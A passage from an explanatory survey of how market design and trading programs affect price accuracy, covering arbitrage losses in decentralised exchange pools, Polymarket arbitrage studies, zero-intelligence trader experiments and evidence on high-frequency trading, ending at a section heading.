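This is adverse selection, but the informed trader needs no private knowledge of the asset's value. A pool loses to anyone who sees the current price on another exchange and trades on it quickly, because the formula can adjust to that price only through a losing trade. Loss-versus-rebalancing is therefore what the pool's investors pay to have others correct their quotes, which benefits traders who only want to buy at a fair price.

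Investors can easily overlook this cost. In a large pool for ether and a dollar-backed coin on the exchange Uniswap, Milionis and colleagues found that exposure to the price of ether explained 99.991 percent of the variance in returns. Fees minus arbitrage losses accounted for the other 0.009 percent.

### How closely pools follow outside prices

Milionis and colleagues assume that arbitrageurs pay no fees and trade instantly, so in their model the pool's price always equals the outside price. Real pools lag behind the outside price, partly because they charge fees. With a fee of 0.3 percent and a pool price of 2,000, arbitrage is profitable only when the outside price leaves the range from about 1,994 to 2,006. Pools also lag because trades wait for the next block of transactions. Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts many of these pools, adds a block every 12 seconds. A coin that moves 5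 percent on a typical day moves only about 0.06 percent in 12 seconds, so in quiet times the fee matters more than the wait.

*Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) models the price gap between pools and centralised exchanges with sudden jumps included, and its estimates of arbitrage profits are orders of magnitude above those of earlier models without jumps. It concludes that faster blocks would probably not reduce these profits much, because a jump opens the gap all at once.

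In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimated how much arbitrageurs earn from keeping prices in Ethereum's pools in line with those on centralized exchanges. They identified 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025 that looked like one half of such an arbitrage, and estimated that 19 firms had earned 233.8 million dollars from them, or about 32 dollars a trade. Part of this came from the pools' investors and part from customers whose own orders had pushed a pool's price out of line. The blockchain records only the trade with the pool, so they had to infer the value of the trade on the centralized exchange. For each firm, they used Binance prices at the moment, within about ten seconds of the block, when its trades had typically been most profitable.

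The daily number of these trades rose about sevenfold over the period, while the number of major firms making them fell from 23 to 11. Three firms earned about three-quarters of the total, but they had to share the proceeds with the builders who assemble each block and decide whose trade comes first. According to *Second Thoughts* (2026), arbitrage against centralised exchanges makes up the largest part of trading on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges. A pool's price is accurate to within about the pool's trading fee most of the time because a few fast firms trade whenever it differs enough from prices on other exchanges.

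One remedy, which *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* (2026) proposes, is to feed the outside price into the formula through a data feed called an oracle. This spares investors much of the arbitrage loss, but the pool then adds little to price discovery, and any error in the feed becomes an error in the pool's quotes. The risk is greatest for rarely traded coins, whose market price is cheap to manipulate. Many of these coins also start out on decentralised exchanges, so at first there may be no better price to copy.

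### Learning agents without an outside price

Two papers from late 2026 study learning programs that trade against a formula. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three types of trading program by trial and error on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded one type for steady returns, one for frequent trading (a stand-in for manipulators) and one for following recent trends.

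The trend followers lost more than 2 percent in an hour most often, but their bad spells were short. The manipulators had the fewest bad spells, but theirs lasted the longest. These results come from one training run per setting, and with one of the two training methods the steady-return agent stopped trading on two of the coins. More importantly, each agent traded alone against recorded prices that it could not move, and the researchers assumed the formula without simulating it. The experiment therefore can't show whether learning agents make a pool's price more accurate.

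The companion theory, in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), lets the agents move the price. A group of trend followers always buys after a rise and sells after a fall. Other traders can trade with them, trade against them or stay out. Trading against them always loses money, since their next order tends to push the price further the same way and there is no outside price to bring it back. Trading with them becomes more profitable as more traders do it.

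Almost all learning agents therefore end up following the trend, or almost none do. In a numerical example, the share following the trend fell to 1 percent when it started at 15 percent and rose to 98 percent when it started at 40 percent. In the second case, the average run of falling prices lengthened from 2.6 periods to 3.6. Market makers who earn a spread for taking the other side shortened the runs to 2.0 periods when nobody was following the trend. But they all left once the money following the trend passed a threshold, and they came back only after it had fallen well below that level.

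Aldridge concludes that the correction has to come from arbitrage with an outside market or from traders paid to provide it. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that every position closes after one period and that nobody has any idea what the coin is worth. A patient trader with an estimate of the coin's value could profit from betting against the herd, as the informed traders in the previous section did. The result is best read as a warning about assets that nobody can value and that trade nowhere else.

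### Arbitrage on prediction markets

A prediction market usually has no outside price to copy, but its own prices must be consistent with each other. If exactly one candidate can win an election, a set of one "yes" share in each candidate pays exactly 1 dollar. If the set costs 0.96 dollars, a trader who buys it is certain to gain 0.04 dollars. Researchers can detect this kind of mispricing without knowing any true probabilities, but the test is limited because prices that add up to 1 dollar can still all be wrong.

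Polymarket, a large prediction market on a blockchain, started with constant-product pools and switched to an order book in late 2022, so the two can be compared. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, reconstructed prices from both periods. In the pools, many mispricings stayed open for over 50 minutes and some for more than a day. They were also tiny. A trader who had caught the largest one in each of 51 events would have made 5,185 dollars in total, hardly enough to justify writing a program.

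The order book did not make such gaps disappear. In the spring of 2026, 59 percent of the mispricings whose duration Gebele and colleagues examined lasted at least 50 minutes, while the rest typically closed within about 16 seconds. Whether gaps persisted depended on whether a trader could collect the gain at once. Polymarket lets people exchange "no" shares in several candidates for cash and "yes" shares in the others that together pay the same. It offers no reverse exchange, so a trader exploiting a gap in that direction has to wait for the result with his money tied up. The researchers counted 36 profitable mispricings in the direction with an exchange and 2,098 in the other. Where the exchange was available, the median profit per exchange fell from about 1 dollar in mid-2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, as one would expect when more arbitrageurs compete.

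Estimates of the total differ widely. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, put arbitrage profits on Polymarket at about 40 million dollars in the year to April 2025, of which 29 million came from events with several outcomes. Gebele and colleagues found 291,424 dollars for such events over the same year. Much of the gap comes from how each study defines arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues combined purchases that one account made within about an hour, whereas Gebele and colleagues allowed only about ten seconds for exchanges and ten minutes for complete sets. Someone who buys "yes" at 0.40 and then buys "no" at 0.40 half an hour later, after the news has turned, has locked in 20 cents, but she took a risk in between and the prices were never inconsistent at any one moment. The stricter figure is therefore the better measure of inconsistent prices.

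Simple price inconsistencies are now very rare in markets where many people trade. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) searched 75 million order book snapshots from 3,042 basketball markets and found seven occasions during games when a trader could have profited from inconsistent "yes" and "no" prices.

Aldridge points out that prediction markets moved from formulas to order books while crypto exchanges moved from order books to formulas. She argues that a subsidised formula is worth its cost when there are few traders, and that once there are enough of them, they can quote prices to one another.

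### Bets on combinations of events

Formulas are still very useful for bets that few people want to take the other side of, such as "France and Spain both win". In principle, Hanson's rule can price all these bets consistently by treating every possible combination of results as an outcome. The worst-case loss grows slowly with the number of combinations. For 63 matches with b = 100, it is 6,300 · ln 2, or 4,367 dollars, the same as for 63 separate markets.

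Computing prices is hard because 63 matches have 2⁶³ possible combinations of results, about nine billion billion. To price a bet, the program has to add up exp(q/b) over all the combinations in which the bet wins. Going through every combination at a billion a second would take 292 years. If people bet only on single matches, the sum splits into 63 small ones that are quick to compute, but bets that link matches prevent this.

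*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) proves that even tight limits on the permitted bets don't make exact prices easy to compute in general, because an exact price can reveal the answer to a hard counting problem. If traders hold a very large number of shares in each of many bets of the form "A wins or B wins", the combinations in which every bet pays outweigh all the others in the cost function's sum. That total therefore reveals how many such combinations there are. Nobody knows a fast way to count them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

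Operators therefore have to approximate prices or restrict what people can bet on. In a knockout tournament, for example, a program can quickly compute exact prices for bets on which team wins a given match. For bets on the finishing order of a race, the 2008 paper estimates prices by adapting an algorithm that learns rankings.

A third approach gives each bet its own small market and has a program look for contradictions between their prices. Suppose "A wins" trades at 0.60, "B wins" at 0.70 and "both win" at 0.25. The program can buy "both win" for 0.25, "A doesn't win" for 0.40 and "B doesn't win" for 0.30. That costs 0.95, and at least one of the three shares always pays 1 dollar. The purchases push the prices towards consistency, and the operator can use the profit to reduce its own loss. But the program can check only some of the contradictions, so others may remain.

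Polymarket leaves this checking to traders, who have mostly not done it. Saguillo and colleagues looked for linked markets on the 2024 American elections, such as one on who would win a state and another on the winning margin. They used a language model to classify 46,360 pairs, and it labelled 1,576 as dependent. After an automatic filter and a check by hand, only 13 pairs allowed the kind of arbitrage they had defined. Traders had exploited five of them, for roughly 95,000 dollars out of the 40 million. The gaps mostly appeared when little money was available to trade, so traders could make little from them.

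## The view that market rules do most of the work

A pool or prediction market that sets prices by formula needs traders who can tell when those prices are wrong. But traders may need to know very little for a market to get goods to the people who value them most. In the early 1990s the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that made offers at random, and the market still realised nearly all the possible gains from trade. They concluded that the market's rules produced most of the efficiency that economists had credited to traders' intelligence.

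*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) traces the method to a 1962 paper by the Chicago economist Gary Becker. Becker asked what follows if consumers choose at random among the things they can afford. Suppose that each person has 100 dollars and spends a random part of it on bread. On average they spend 50, which buys 50 loaves at a dollar each but only 25 at two dollars. People buy less when the price rises because they can no longer afford the larger purchases, even though nobody has compared bread with anything else. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational".

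### Random offers in a double auction

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, used six programs as buyers and six as sellers in a continuous double auction. As in Smith's experiment, each buyer had a private value and each seller a private cost for every unit. On its turn, a program picked a price at random between 1 and 200. Bids and asks matched as in an order book, except that the exchange deleted all other offers after every trade. The programs had no memory, ignored past prices and did not try to make a profit, so Gode and Sunder called them zero-intelligence traders.

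One version could pick any price in the range, even one that lost money. The other obeyed a no-loss rule, so that a buyer who valued a unit at 120 bid at most 120, and a seller whose unit cost 70 asked at least 70. Gode and Sunder ran both versions in five markets with different supply and demand, and had business students trade in the same markets. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the average allocative efficiency:

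| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Programs without the no-loss rule | 78.3% |
| Programs with the no-loss rule | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

The no-loss rule recovered about 20 of the 22 points that the unrestricted programs lost. The people had four minutes per period, compared with 30 seconds for the programs, and an incentive to make money, but they did no better than the programs that followed the rule. Gode and Sunder put the effect of human motivation and thinking at "a second-order magnitude at best".

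The rule also helped prices move toward equilibrium. In a market with an equilibrium price of 80, prices jumped about throughout when programs could trade at a loss, but drew closer to 80 over each period when the rule was in force. Human traders did show one sign of learning. Ladley notes that their profits moved slightly closer to equilibrium amounts from one period to the next, while the programs' profits did not.

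### Why so little is lost

The no-loss rule alone can't produce this result, since traders can still waste gains by dealing with the wrong partners, as in the earlier example with three buyers and three sellers. The waste is much larger in an example from Tubaro, where five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total gain is 15, but if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, the five trades together gain only 5.

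The auction makes such pairings unlikely, because only the highest bid and the lowest ask count, and a zero-intelligence buyer with a high value tends to bid high. Suppose two buyers compete for one unit that costs the seller nothing, and the higher bid wins. The unit is worth 10 to one buyer and less to the rival. Under the no-loss rule, each bids at random between zero and his value, so the rival wins less than half the time. Without the rule, both bid at random over the same wide range, so the rival wins half the time whatever the unit is worth to him.

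| Rival's value | Chance that the rival wins under the rule | Gain lost if he wins | Average loss with the rule | Average loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5% | 9 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

A rival who values the unit almost as highly as the buyer who values it most will win often, but little value is lost when that happens. A rival with hardly any use for the unit rarely wins. The average loss is largest for rivals in between, and it grows with their number. If many buyers valued the unit at 5, one of them would win about half the time, and the average loss would double to 2.5. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, therefore explain efficiency both by the rules and by the shape of supply and demand among the traders who should not trade.

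Traders can also miss profitable trades. Return to Tubaro's example, and let sellers ask at random between their cost and 10. If a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c make one offer each, the chance that they agree is

(v − c)² / (2v(10 − c))

The buyer at 10 and the seller at 1 agree 45 percent of the time. The buyer at 6 and the seller at 5 agree 1.7 percent of the time, and would need about 41 attempts for an even chance of a trade. So the trades that fail are mostly those with little to gain, and missing the second trade would lose 1 of the 15 units of possible gain. With several rounds of bidding, many of these low-gain trades happen too.

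The order of trades also explains why prices approach equilibrium. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early, at prices that may be far from equilibrium. The remaining traders can offer only within narrower ranges, so the last trades take place close to the equilibrium price. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder found an exchange can raise efficiency further by collecting all offers before matching any, though this slows price discovery.

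### Price ceilings, supply chains and two goods

Market rules can have effects that traders who calculate perfectly would never produce. In laboratory markets with people, a price ceiling lowers prices even when it is above the equilibrium price. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder reproduced five of the seven known effects of such price limits with zero-intelligence traders. These traders choose prices at random, so a seller with a cost of 40 who can ask up to 200 asks 120 on average, and a ceiling of 100 lowers that average to 70. Among people, the effect on prices disappears if the ceiling is imposed after the market has settled, presumably because they have learned the going price by then.

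Duffy describes an experiment in which Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder linked as many as ten markets through dealers who bought in one and sold in the next. When the dealers could not hold stock, efficiency was close to 100 percent. When they could build up large positions, prices stayed near equilibrium, but the dealers traded a great deal among themselves and efficiency fell.

All these experiments fix in advance what each unit is worth to each trader. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, instead let traders swap two goods, so that the value of one depends on how much a trader has of the other. Each program could identify the small swaps that would leave it better off, and it made random offers among those. In all four simulated economies, trading continued until no further swap could help one side without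 hurting the other, which economists call Pareto efficiency. This is to be expected, since random offers will eventually hit on any swap that benefits both sides.

Many allocations are Pareto efficient, however, and they differ in who gets more. Over 100 runs, the simulations ended near the competitive equilibrium but clustered around a slightly different point. In a human session, 28 people traded red and green chips. One group reached 93 percent of its equilibrium payoff and the other 110 percent, at an average price of 0.64 green chips per red chip instead of 0.49. The session is weak support for the theory because it was run only once and the participants walked around the room looking for partners instead of using an auction.

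Duffy describes how Sean Crockett, Stephen Spear and Sunder closed the gap by adding one rule to the programs. After each period, a program checks whether what it gave away was worth more, at the closing price, than what it received. If so, it requires a better deal next time. The three proved that programs with this rule reach the competitive equilibrium, which took about six periods in simulations. People in a later experiment also moved toward the equilibrium but had not reached it after ten periods, because most of them accepted any trade that left them better off.

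### Whose rule is the no-loss rule?

Gode and Sunder called the no-loss rule "market discipline", reasoning that a market stops its members from making trades they could not settle. Gjerstad and Shachat reject this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. An exchange can check that a buyer who bids 150 has 150 in cash, but it can't check that the good is worth 150 to her and has no reason to try. To enforce the rule, it would have to learn what the good is worth to each buyer and confiscate any cash beyond that. The rule therefore describes traders who refuse bad deals, and their behaviour causes the rise in efficiency from 78 to 99 percent.

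This objection is right, and it narrows the claim. An auction with traders who will accept losses wastes a fifth of the gains from trade. But traders still need very little skill compared with the optimising that textbooks assume. A programmer can write the no-loss rule in one line, provided the program is given what the good is worth to its owner. Duffy suspects that this is the more demanding assumption, and it usually fails for a financial asset.

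### Prices need some learning

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price in a zero-intelligence market can differ substantially from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose ten sellers can each supply a unit at a cost of 50, and five buyers each value a unit at 100. Sellers outnumber buyers, so the equilibrium price is 50. No seller asks less than 50, so trades happen only at or above the equilibrium price. If one buyer and one seller quote at random until they agree, they trade at 75 on average. Given enough time, all five buyers get a unit, so the allocation is fully efficient even though the average price is above equilibrium.

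People do better than this. Brewer and Ratan (2017) recall in *The Double Auction Market and Inequality* that prices reach equilibrium, though slowly, in laboratory markets where one side should earn all the profit.

Cliff and Bruten therefore gave each program a profit margin and a simple way to adjust it. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, sets out the rules for a seller. If a trade takes place at or above its own price, the seller raises its margin, since it could have asked for more. It lowers its margin if a bid at or below its price is accepted, or if a rival's offer at or below its price is not. Each adjustment moves the seller's price part of the way toward the latest quote. The prices these programs produced were significantly closer to human price data than those of zero-intelligence traders.

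Gjerstad and Shachat doubt that the original zero-intelligence prices converged. In 150 simulated periods, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for zero-intelligence traders, compared with 1.70 for people and 1.74 for programs that estimated from past offers which prices others would accept. Prices in the zero-intelligence market appear to converge because the most valuable trades are over, and they jump about again as soon as the next period starts. Duffy describes an experiment by Paul Brewer and others that removed this effect by replacing each unit as soon as somebody traded it. Prices then never settled among zero-intelligence traders, but they still did among human traders.

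### A chance to quote again

LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, found that much of the efficiency in Gode and Sunder's design depends on the exchange deleting all offers after every trade, which makes everyone who still wants to trade pick a new price. They simulated markets of 200 traders, each with one unit to buy or sell, 500 times with this deletion and 500 times without it. Average efficiency was 91 percent with deletion and 50 percent without. The worst run with deletion reached 76 percent, and the best run without it reached 68 percent.

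Without deletion, each trader in these simulations gets only one chance to quote. A buyer who values the good at 0.9 and happens to bid 0.1 is stuck with that bid until the end. LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, also find that learning raises efficiency sharply in this setting but lowers it slightly when traders can draw new prices. So the finding that intelligence hardly matters depends on a rule that few people had noticed.

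The original design cleared the order book after every trade. Real exchanges don't do this, but their traders can replace their orders at any time. LiCalzi and colleagues found that redrawing only some of the offers was enough for high efficiency. Brewer and Ratan kept offers in the book and let each program improve its own about once every ten seconds, and their zero-intelligence markets reached 99 percent efficiency. Clearing the book matters only because it gives traders another try, which they can also get by revising their offers.

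### When traders wait for others to quote

Brewer and Ratan also asked whether the auction distributes profit as theory predicts. They built two markets with the same total supply and demand. In one, each of the 40 traders should earn 205 at equilibrium. In the other, equilibrium profits range from 110 to 300. With only zero-intelligence traders, luck made profits unequal in any single period, but over 10,000 periods profits came close to the predicted amounts, so the market by itself did not increase the initial inequality.

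They then replaced some of the programs with "snipers", which follow the economist Todd Kaplan's strategy, the winner of a tournament of 30 trading programs. A sniper posts no offers. It waits until the bid and the ask are within 10 of each other, or until someone offers a better price than any in the previous period, and then takes the offer. Near the close it accepts any profitable offer. The table shows the market where everyone should earn the same. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all earn the same to nearly 1 when one trader earns everything.

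| Share of snipers | Average efficiency | Average Gini coefficient in one period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 98.2% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 95.7% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 76.5% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 45.1% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 0.95 |

Two snipers can't trade with each other, since neither posts an offer. When 95 percent of traders are snipers, one buyer and one seller, with three units each, post all the quotes, so at most six trades can happen, compared with about 40 at equilibrium.

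Brewer and Ratan conclude that Gode and Sunder's claim that thinking plays a minor role does not extend to markets where most traders use other strategies. The lower rows of the table show extreme cases, though. Once snipers made up a fifth of the market, they earned less than the programs that did the quoting, so a sniper that could change its strategy would start to quote. A market of zero-intelligence traders is unlikely to last either. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman searched for better strategies using reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, and found profitable ways to deviate from the zero-intelligence ones.

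### When nobody knows the value

Sunder (2023) restates this view in *The importance of structural rationality*, writing that some important market outcomes are robust to trader intelligence while others are sensitive to it. Allocation among people who know their own values is robust. An asset's price is a harder case, because what a buyer should pay depends on future payouts, and no trader can obey a no-loss rule without estimating them.

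Duffy's survey covers simulations in which Duffy and Utku Ünver had programs trade a laboratory asset whose fundamental value falls steadily as it pays dividends. The programs offered random prices, pulled towards the previous period's average price, and no rule kept them from paying more than the asset was worth. The price climbed far above fundamental value and then crashed, much as it does when inexperienced people trade the same asset. The double auction, which allocates goods so well, did not prevent this.

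People can sometimes get an asset's price right by learning from the market, even when no participant has the full information. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) tested this in an unusually difficult setting in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*. In each round, one of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. Each state had its own asset, which paid 20 points if that state was true and nothing otherwise. If Y was true, four traders in one market learned that the state wasn't X, and four in a separate market learned that it wasn't Z. Neither group could see the other's prices. Intermediaries could trade in both markets but were told nothing about which state was true.

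If everyone relied only on private information, the true asset would trade at 10. If prices reflected all traders' information, it would trade at 20 and the others at zero. With six intermediaries, closing prices were closer to the full-information prices than to the private-information prices from the start. With two, they were closer only in the last six of the twelve rounds. By then, 84 percent of the traders who could use only one market correctly named the true state, compared with the 50 percent expected from their own clue alone.

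The intermediaries worked out the state by comparing the two markets, since the informed traders in each were selling the asset they knew to be worthless. They then bought the true asset, which pushed up its price. With only two intermediaries, they earned about 5 points more per round than the other traders in the later rounds, on payoffs of about 320. With six, competition removed this advantage.

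The auction rules stayed the same from round to round, so the improvement with experience came from the traders. Zero-intelligence traders could not have improved this way, because they ignore prices. But Choo and colleagues did not run such programs in their markets, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the result the rules alone would have produced.

### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

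Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested the approach on real trading data in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*. In their model, traders place and cancel orders at random, and the workings of the order book determine the spread and how fast the price wanders. Using the rates at which orders were placed and cancelled for 11 stocks on the London Stock Exchange, the model explained 96 percent of the variation between stocks in the spread and 76 percent of the variation in how fast prices wandered.

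Much of the difference in spreads between stocks therefore follows from how quickly orders arrive and how they accumulate in the book, without reference to traders' strategies. This does not refute Glosten and Milgrom, who attribute the spread to adverse selection. Traders who fear better-informed counterparts may post fewer orders or cancel them sooner, and the model takes the rates of posting and cancelling as given. The model also does not include stocks' fundamental values, so its success is not evidence that London prices were close to them.

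## The view that fast algorithms bring prices closer to value

Nobody knows a share's fundamental value in a real market, so it is hard to establish whether a trader pushes the price towards it. Researchers who study high-frequency trading (HFT) instead look at what the price does next. They treat a move that reverses within seconds as a probable error and one that lasts as a probable response to news. By this test, most studies find that fast traders make prices more accurate, though mainly over very short periods.

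High-frequency trading (HFT) firms trade for their own account, hold positions for seconds or minutes and usually end the day holding almost no shares. The SEC, the American markets regulator, thought they did close to half of US share trading, according to Hendershott's 2011 review for the British government, *High frequency trading and price efficiency*. Their programs can improve prices without using any information about the individual companies. Suppose the S&P 500 index rises. The quotes for most of its shares are now slightly too low, and nobody could correct them all by hand. One program raises its own quotes, and another buys at the old ones before their owners can cancel them. Either way, the share prices catch up with the index. This information is all public, and fast traders have an advantage because they process it first.

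### Lasting changes and passing errors

Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, measured this effect by splitting each price into two parts. Suppose a fund sells a large block of shares and pushes the price from 50.00 to 49.95. If the price is back at 50.00 a few seconds later, the fall was a passing error. If it stays at 49.95, the market has presumably learned something. In symbols,

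pₜ = mₜ + sₜ

where p is the logarithm of the midpoint between bid and ask in second t, m is the permanent part and s is the passing error. Each part has its own equation:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + κ · (unexpected net buying)ₜ + μₜ

sₜ = φ · sₜ₋₁ + ψ · (net buying)ₜ + υₜ

A group's net buying is what it buys minus what it sells, and the unexpected part is what the previous ten seconds of trading did not predict. The permanent part of the price moves only when something new happens, either through trading (κ, kappa) or for other reasons (μ). The error, which is the gap between the price and its permanent part, fades at a rate that depends on φ. This was about 0.5, so half of an error was left after one second and a sixteenth after four. The group brings prices closer to their permanent part if κ is positive, meaning it buys just as the permanent part rises, and ψ (psi) is negative, meaning it buys when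 the current price is too low.

The permanent part is only the level at which the price settles within the day. If a share is 20 percent too expensive all year, the model counts the whole 20 percent as permanent. The model also misses the slow swings away from value that Fama discussed, so a good score means that a trader helps prices reach the market's current valuation quickly.

### What fast traders did on Nasdaq

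The Nasdaq exchange gave Brogaard and colleagues a record of its trades in 120 American stocks during 2008 and 2009, which showed whether each side of a trade was one of 26 high-frequency trading firms. These firms did 42 percent of the trading in the largest stocks and 18 percent in the smallest. The record groups large banks with fast trading desks, such as Goldman Sachs, with the other traders because Nasdaq could not separate the banks' own trades from their customers'.

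The researchers fitted the model separately for each stock and day, using second-by-second data. An unexpected 10,000 dollars of net buying by HFT firms was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in large stocks and 5.16 in medium-sized stocks. In both groups, HFT firms' net buying also tended to run opposite to temporary pricing errors. In small stocks, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

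These totals don't show the sharp difference between market orders, which take liquidity, and waiting limit orders, which supply it. The table gives the estimates in basis points per 10,000 dollars.

| Who and how | Lasting price, large stocks | Lasting price, medium stocks | Passing error, large stocks | Passing error, medium stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFT firms, taking | 0.55 | 9.26 | −0.05 | −3.40 |
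| Others, taking | 0.34 | 6.21 | −0.03 | −2.11 |
| HFT firms, supplying | −0.55 | −10.71 | 0.08 | 3.94 |
| Others, supplying | −0.43 | −6.82 | 0.03 | 2.33 |

HFT firms' market orders are informed in the sense of Glosten and Milgrom's model, and they carry more information per dollar than other traders' market orders. The firms face adverse selection on their waiting orders, which tend to be filled just before the price moves against the firm. Before fees, the firms gained about $7,500 per large stock per day on market orders and lost about $1,800 on waiting orders, even after earning the spread. Nasdaq's rebate for supplying liquidity turned that loss into a profit of about $4,700.

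ψ can be negative because the price has overshot or because it has not yet caught up with some news. Brogaard and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing market orders with the stock's price moves in the preceding seconds. HFT firms' orders tended to go against those moves, which suggests that they corrected overshooting. Other traders' orders tended to follow them, which suggests that they were still bringing old news into the price.

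The temporary pricing errors in the model were small. In a large stock, their standard deviation was about 0.9 basis points, or half a cent on an average share price of 57 dollars, compared with a spread of 3 cents. In small stocks it was about 9 basis points, or 1.6 cents, but HFT firms did less of the trading there.

Surprises in HFT firms' market orders accounted for only about 11 percent of the variance in the lasting price of large stocks, and surprises in other traders' market orders for another 11 percent. Most of the variance came from other sources, which suggests that much of the news reaches prices when traders revise their quotes.

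### Quotes that update themselves

The Nasdaq data can't show what prices would have been like without HFT firms, because other traders would then have behaved differently. Two changes in exchange technology come closer to an experiment.

In early 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to introduce autoquoting, in which a computer published the new best bid and ask whenever the order book changed. Previously a specialist, the exchange's appointed market maker for a stock, had to publish each change by hand. Autoquoting gave trading programs much quicker feedback. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used the timing of its gradual rollout to separate the effect of algorithms from other trends. They found that spreads narrowed and adverse selection fell, especially in large stocks.

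The published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), adds that trades contributed less to price discovery and quotes became more informative. This fits Glosten and Milgrom's model, since a market maker that can read other prices and revise its quotes in time loses less to informed traders and can charge a smaller spread. But the method assumes that autoquoting affected spreads only through algorithms, and fresher quotes would have helped human traders too. The result also covers all trading algorithms, including those that split up pension funds' orders, not only HFT.

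Conrad, Wahal and Xiang (2014), in *High Frequency Quoting, Trading, and the Efficiency of Prices*, used a different test, the variance ratio, on more than 3,000 American stocks from 2009 to 2011. If a price follows a random walk, its past moves do not help to predict the next one, and the variance of its changes grows in proportion to time. The variance of five-minute changes should therefore be 20 times that of 15-second changes. The variance ratio divides the actual five-minute variance by this prediction. If the 15-second variance is 1 and the five-minute variance is 16, the ratio is 0.8 and moves tend to reverse. If the five-minute variance is 24, the ratio is 1.2 and moves tend to continue.

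Conrad and colleagues grouped stocks of similar size and trading activity, then divided each group by how often the best quotes had changed in the previous half hour. In every group, the stocks with more quote changes had ratios closer to 1, by 0.02 to 0.03 on average. These stocks also cost less to trade, by about 1 basis point among the largest and busiest stocks and by up to 6 in the other groups. But when the researchers measured large stocks at intervals of a tenth of a second and one second, the busiest had ratios further from 1 when their quotes changed more often.

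Traders may choose to quote fast in stocks that already have orderly prices. To address this, Conrad and colleagues studied the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which replaced its trading system with one called Arrowhead on 4 January 2010. Arrowhead cut the time needed to handle an order from between one and two seconds to a few milliseconds. Comparing the three months before the change with the three months after, they found 18 percent more quote changes, and variance ratios that were closer to 1 by 0.01 to 0.03 in every half hour of the day. Trading costs fell by about 2 basis points, from about 10.

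On the same day, Tokyo's exchange also let firms place their computers next to its own, reduced the minimum price step for some stocks and relaxed its limits on price moves. The researchers left out stocks whose price step had changed, but they could not remove the effects of the other changes. The old system also recorded time only to the minute, so they had to interpolate price changes within each minute. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from better timestamps.

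Prices could still differ from value even if the variance ratio were 1. In the model of slow price swings that Fama discussed, the ratio over five minutes would be almost exactly 1 while the price stayed wrong for months.

### Earnings announcements

Earnings announcements allow a stronger test because they change a company's value at a known moment. In an efficient market the price should jump to its new level, because a gradual move would let slower traders profit. Most American companies report after the exchanges close, when few people trade and prices are erratic. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, devised a test that can detect jumps in such data and applied it to 50 heavily traded stocks from 2008 to 2020. The price jumped in more than 90 percent of the evening sessions with an announcement and in fewer than 4 percent of those without one.

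A price can also jump too far or not far enough, so the researchers simulated a simple rule that bought after good earnings surprises, sold after bad ones and closed the position at 6:30 p.m. Over the whole period, a trader who got the first price after the announcement would have earned 1.80 percent per trade on average. Paying the actual spread reduced this to 0.72 percent, and waiting five seconds reduced it to 0.41 percent. With longer delays, the return was not statistically significant.

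Most of the profit came from the early years. From 2008 to 2015 the rule still earned 0.80 percent after a ten-second delay. From 2016 to 2020 it made money only for a trader who paid no spread, and with a delay its average return could be negative. These later prices were efficient by the weaker standard that Fama preferred, which allows for trading costs.

The study does not identify who was trading, so faster algorithms are only a likely cause of the change. It also covers some of the most heavily traded stocks in the world. Grégoire and Martineau had examined a broader set of companies and found evening spreads so wide that even a trader who knew the closing price in advance could not have covered the cost of trading. There was no profit to be made in that case either, but an investor could learn much less from the quotes about what the share was worth.

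### Fast traders and faster ones

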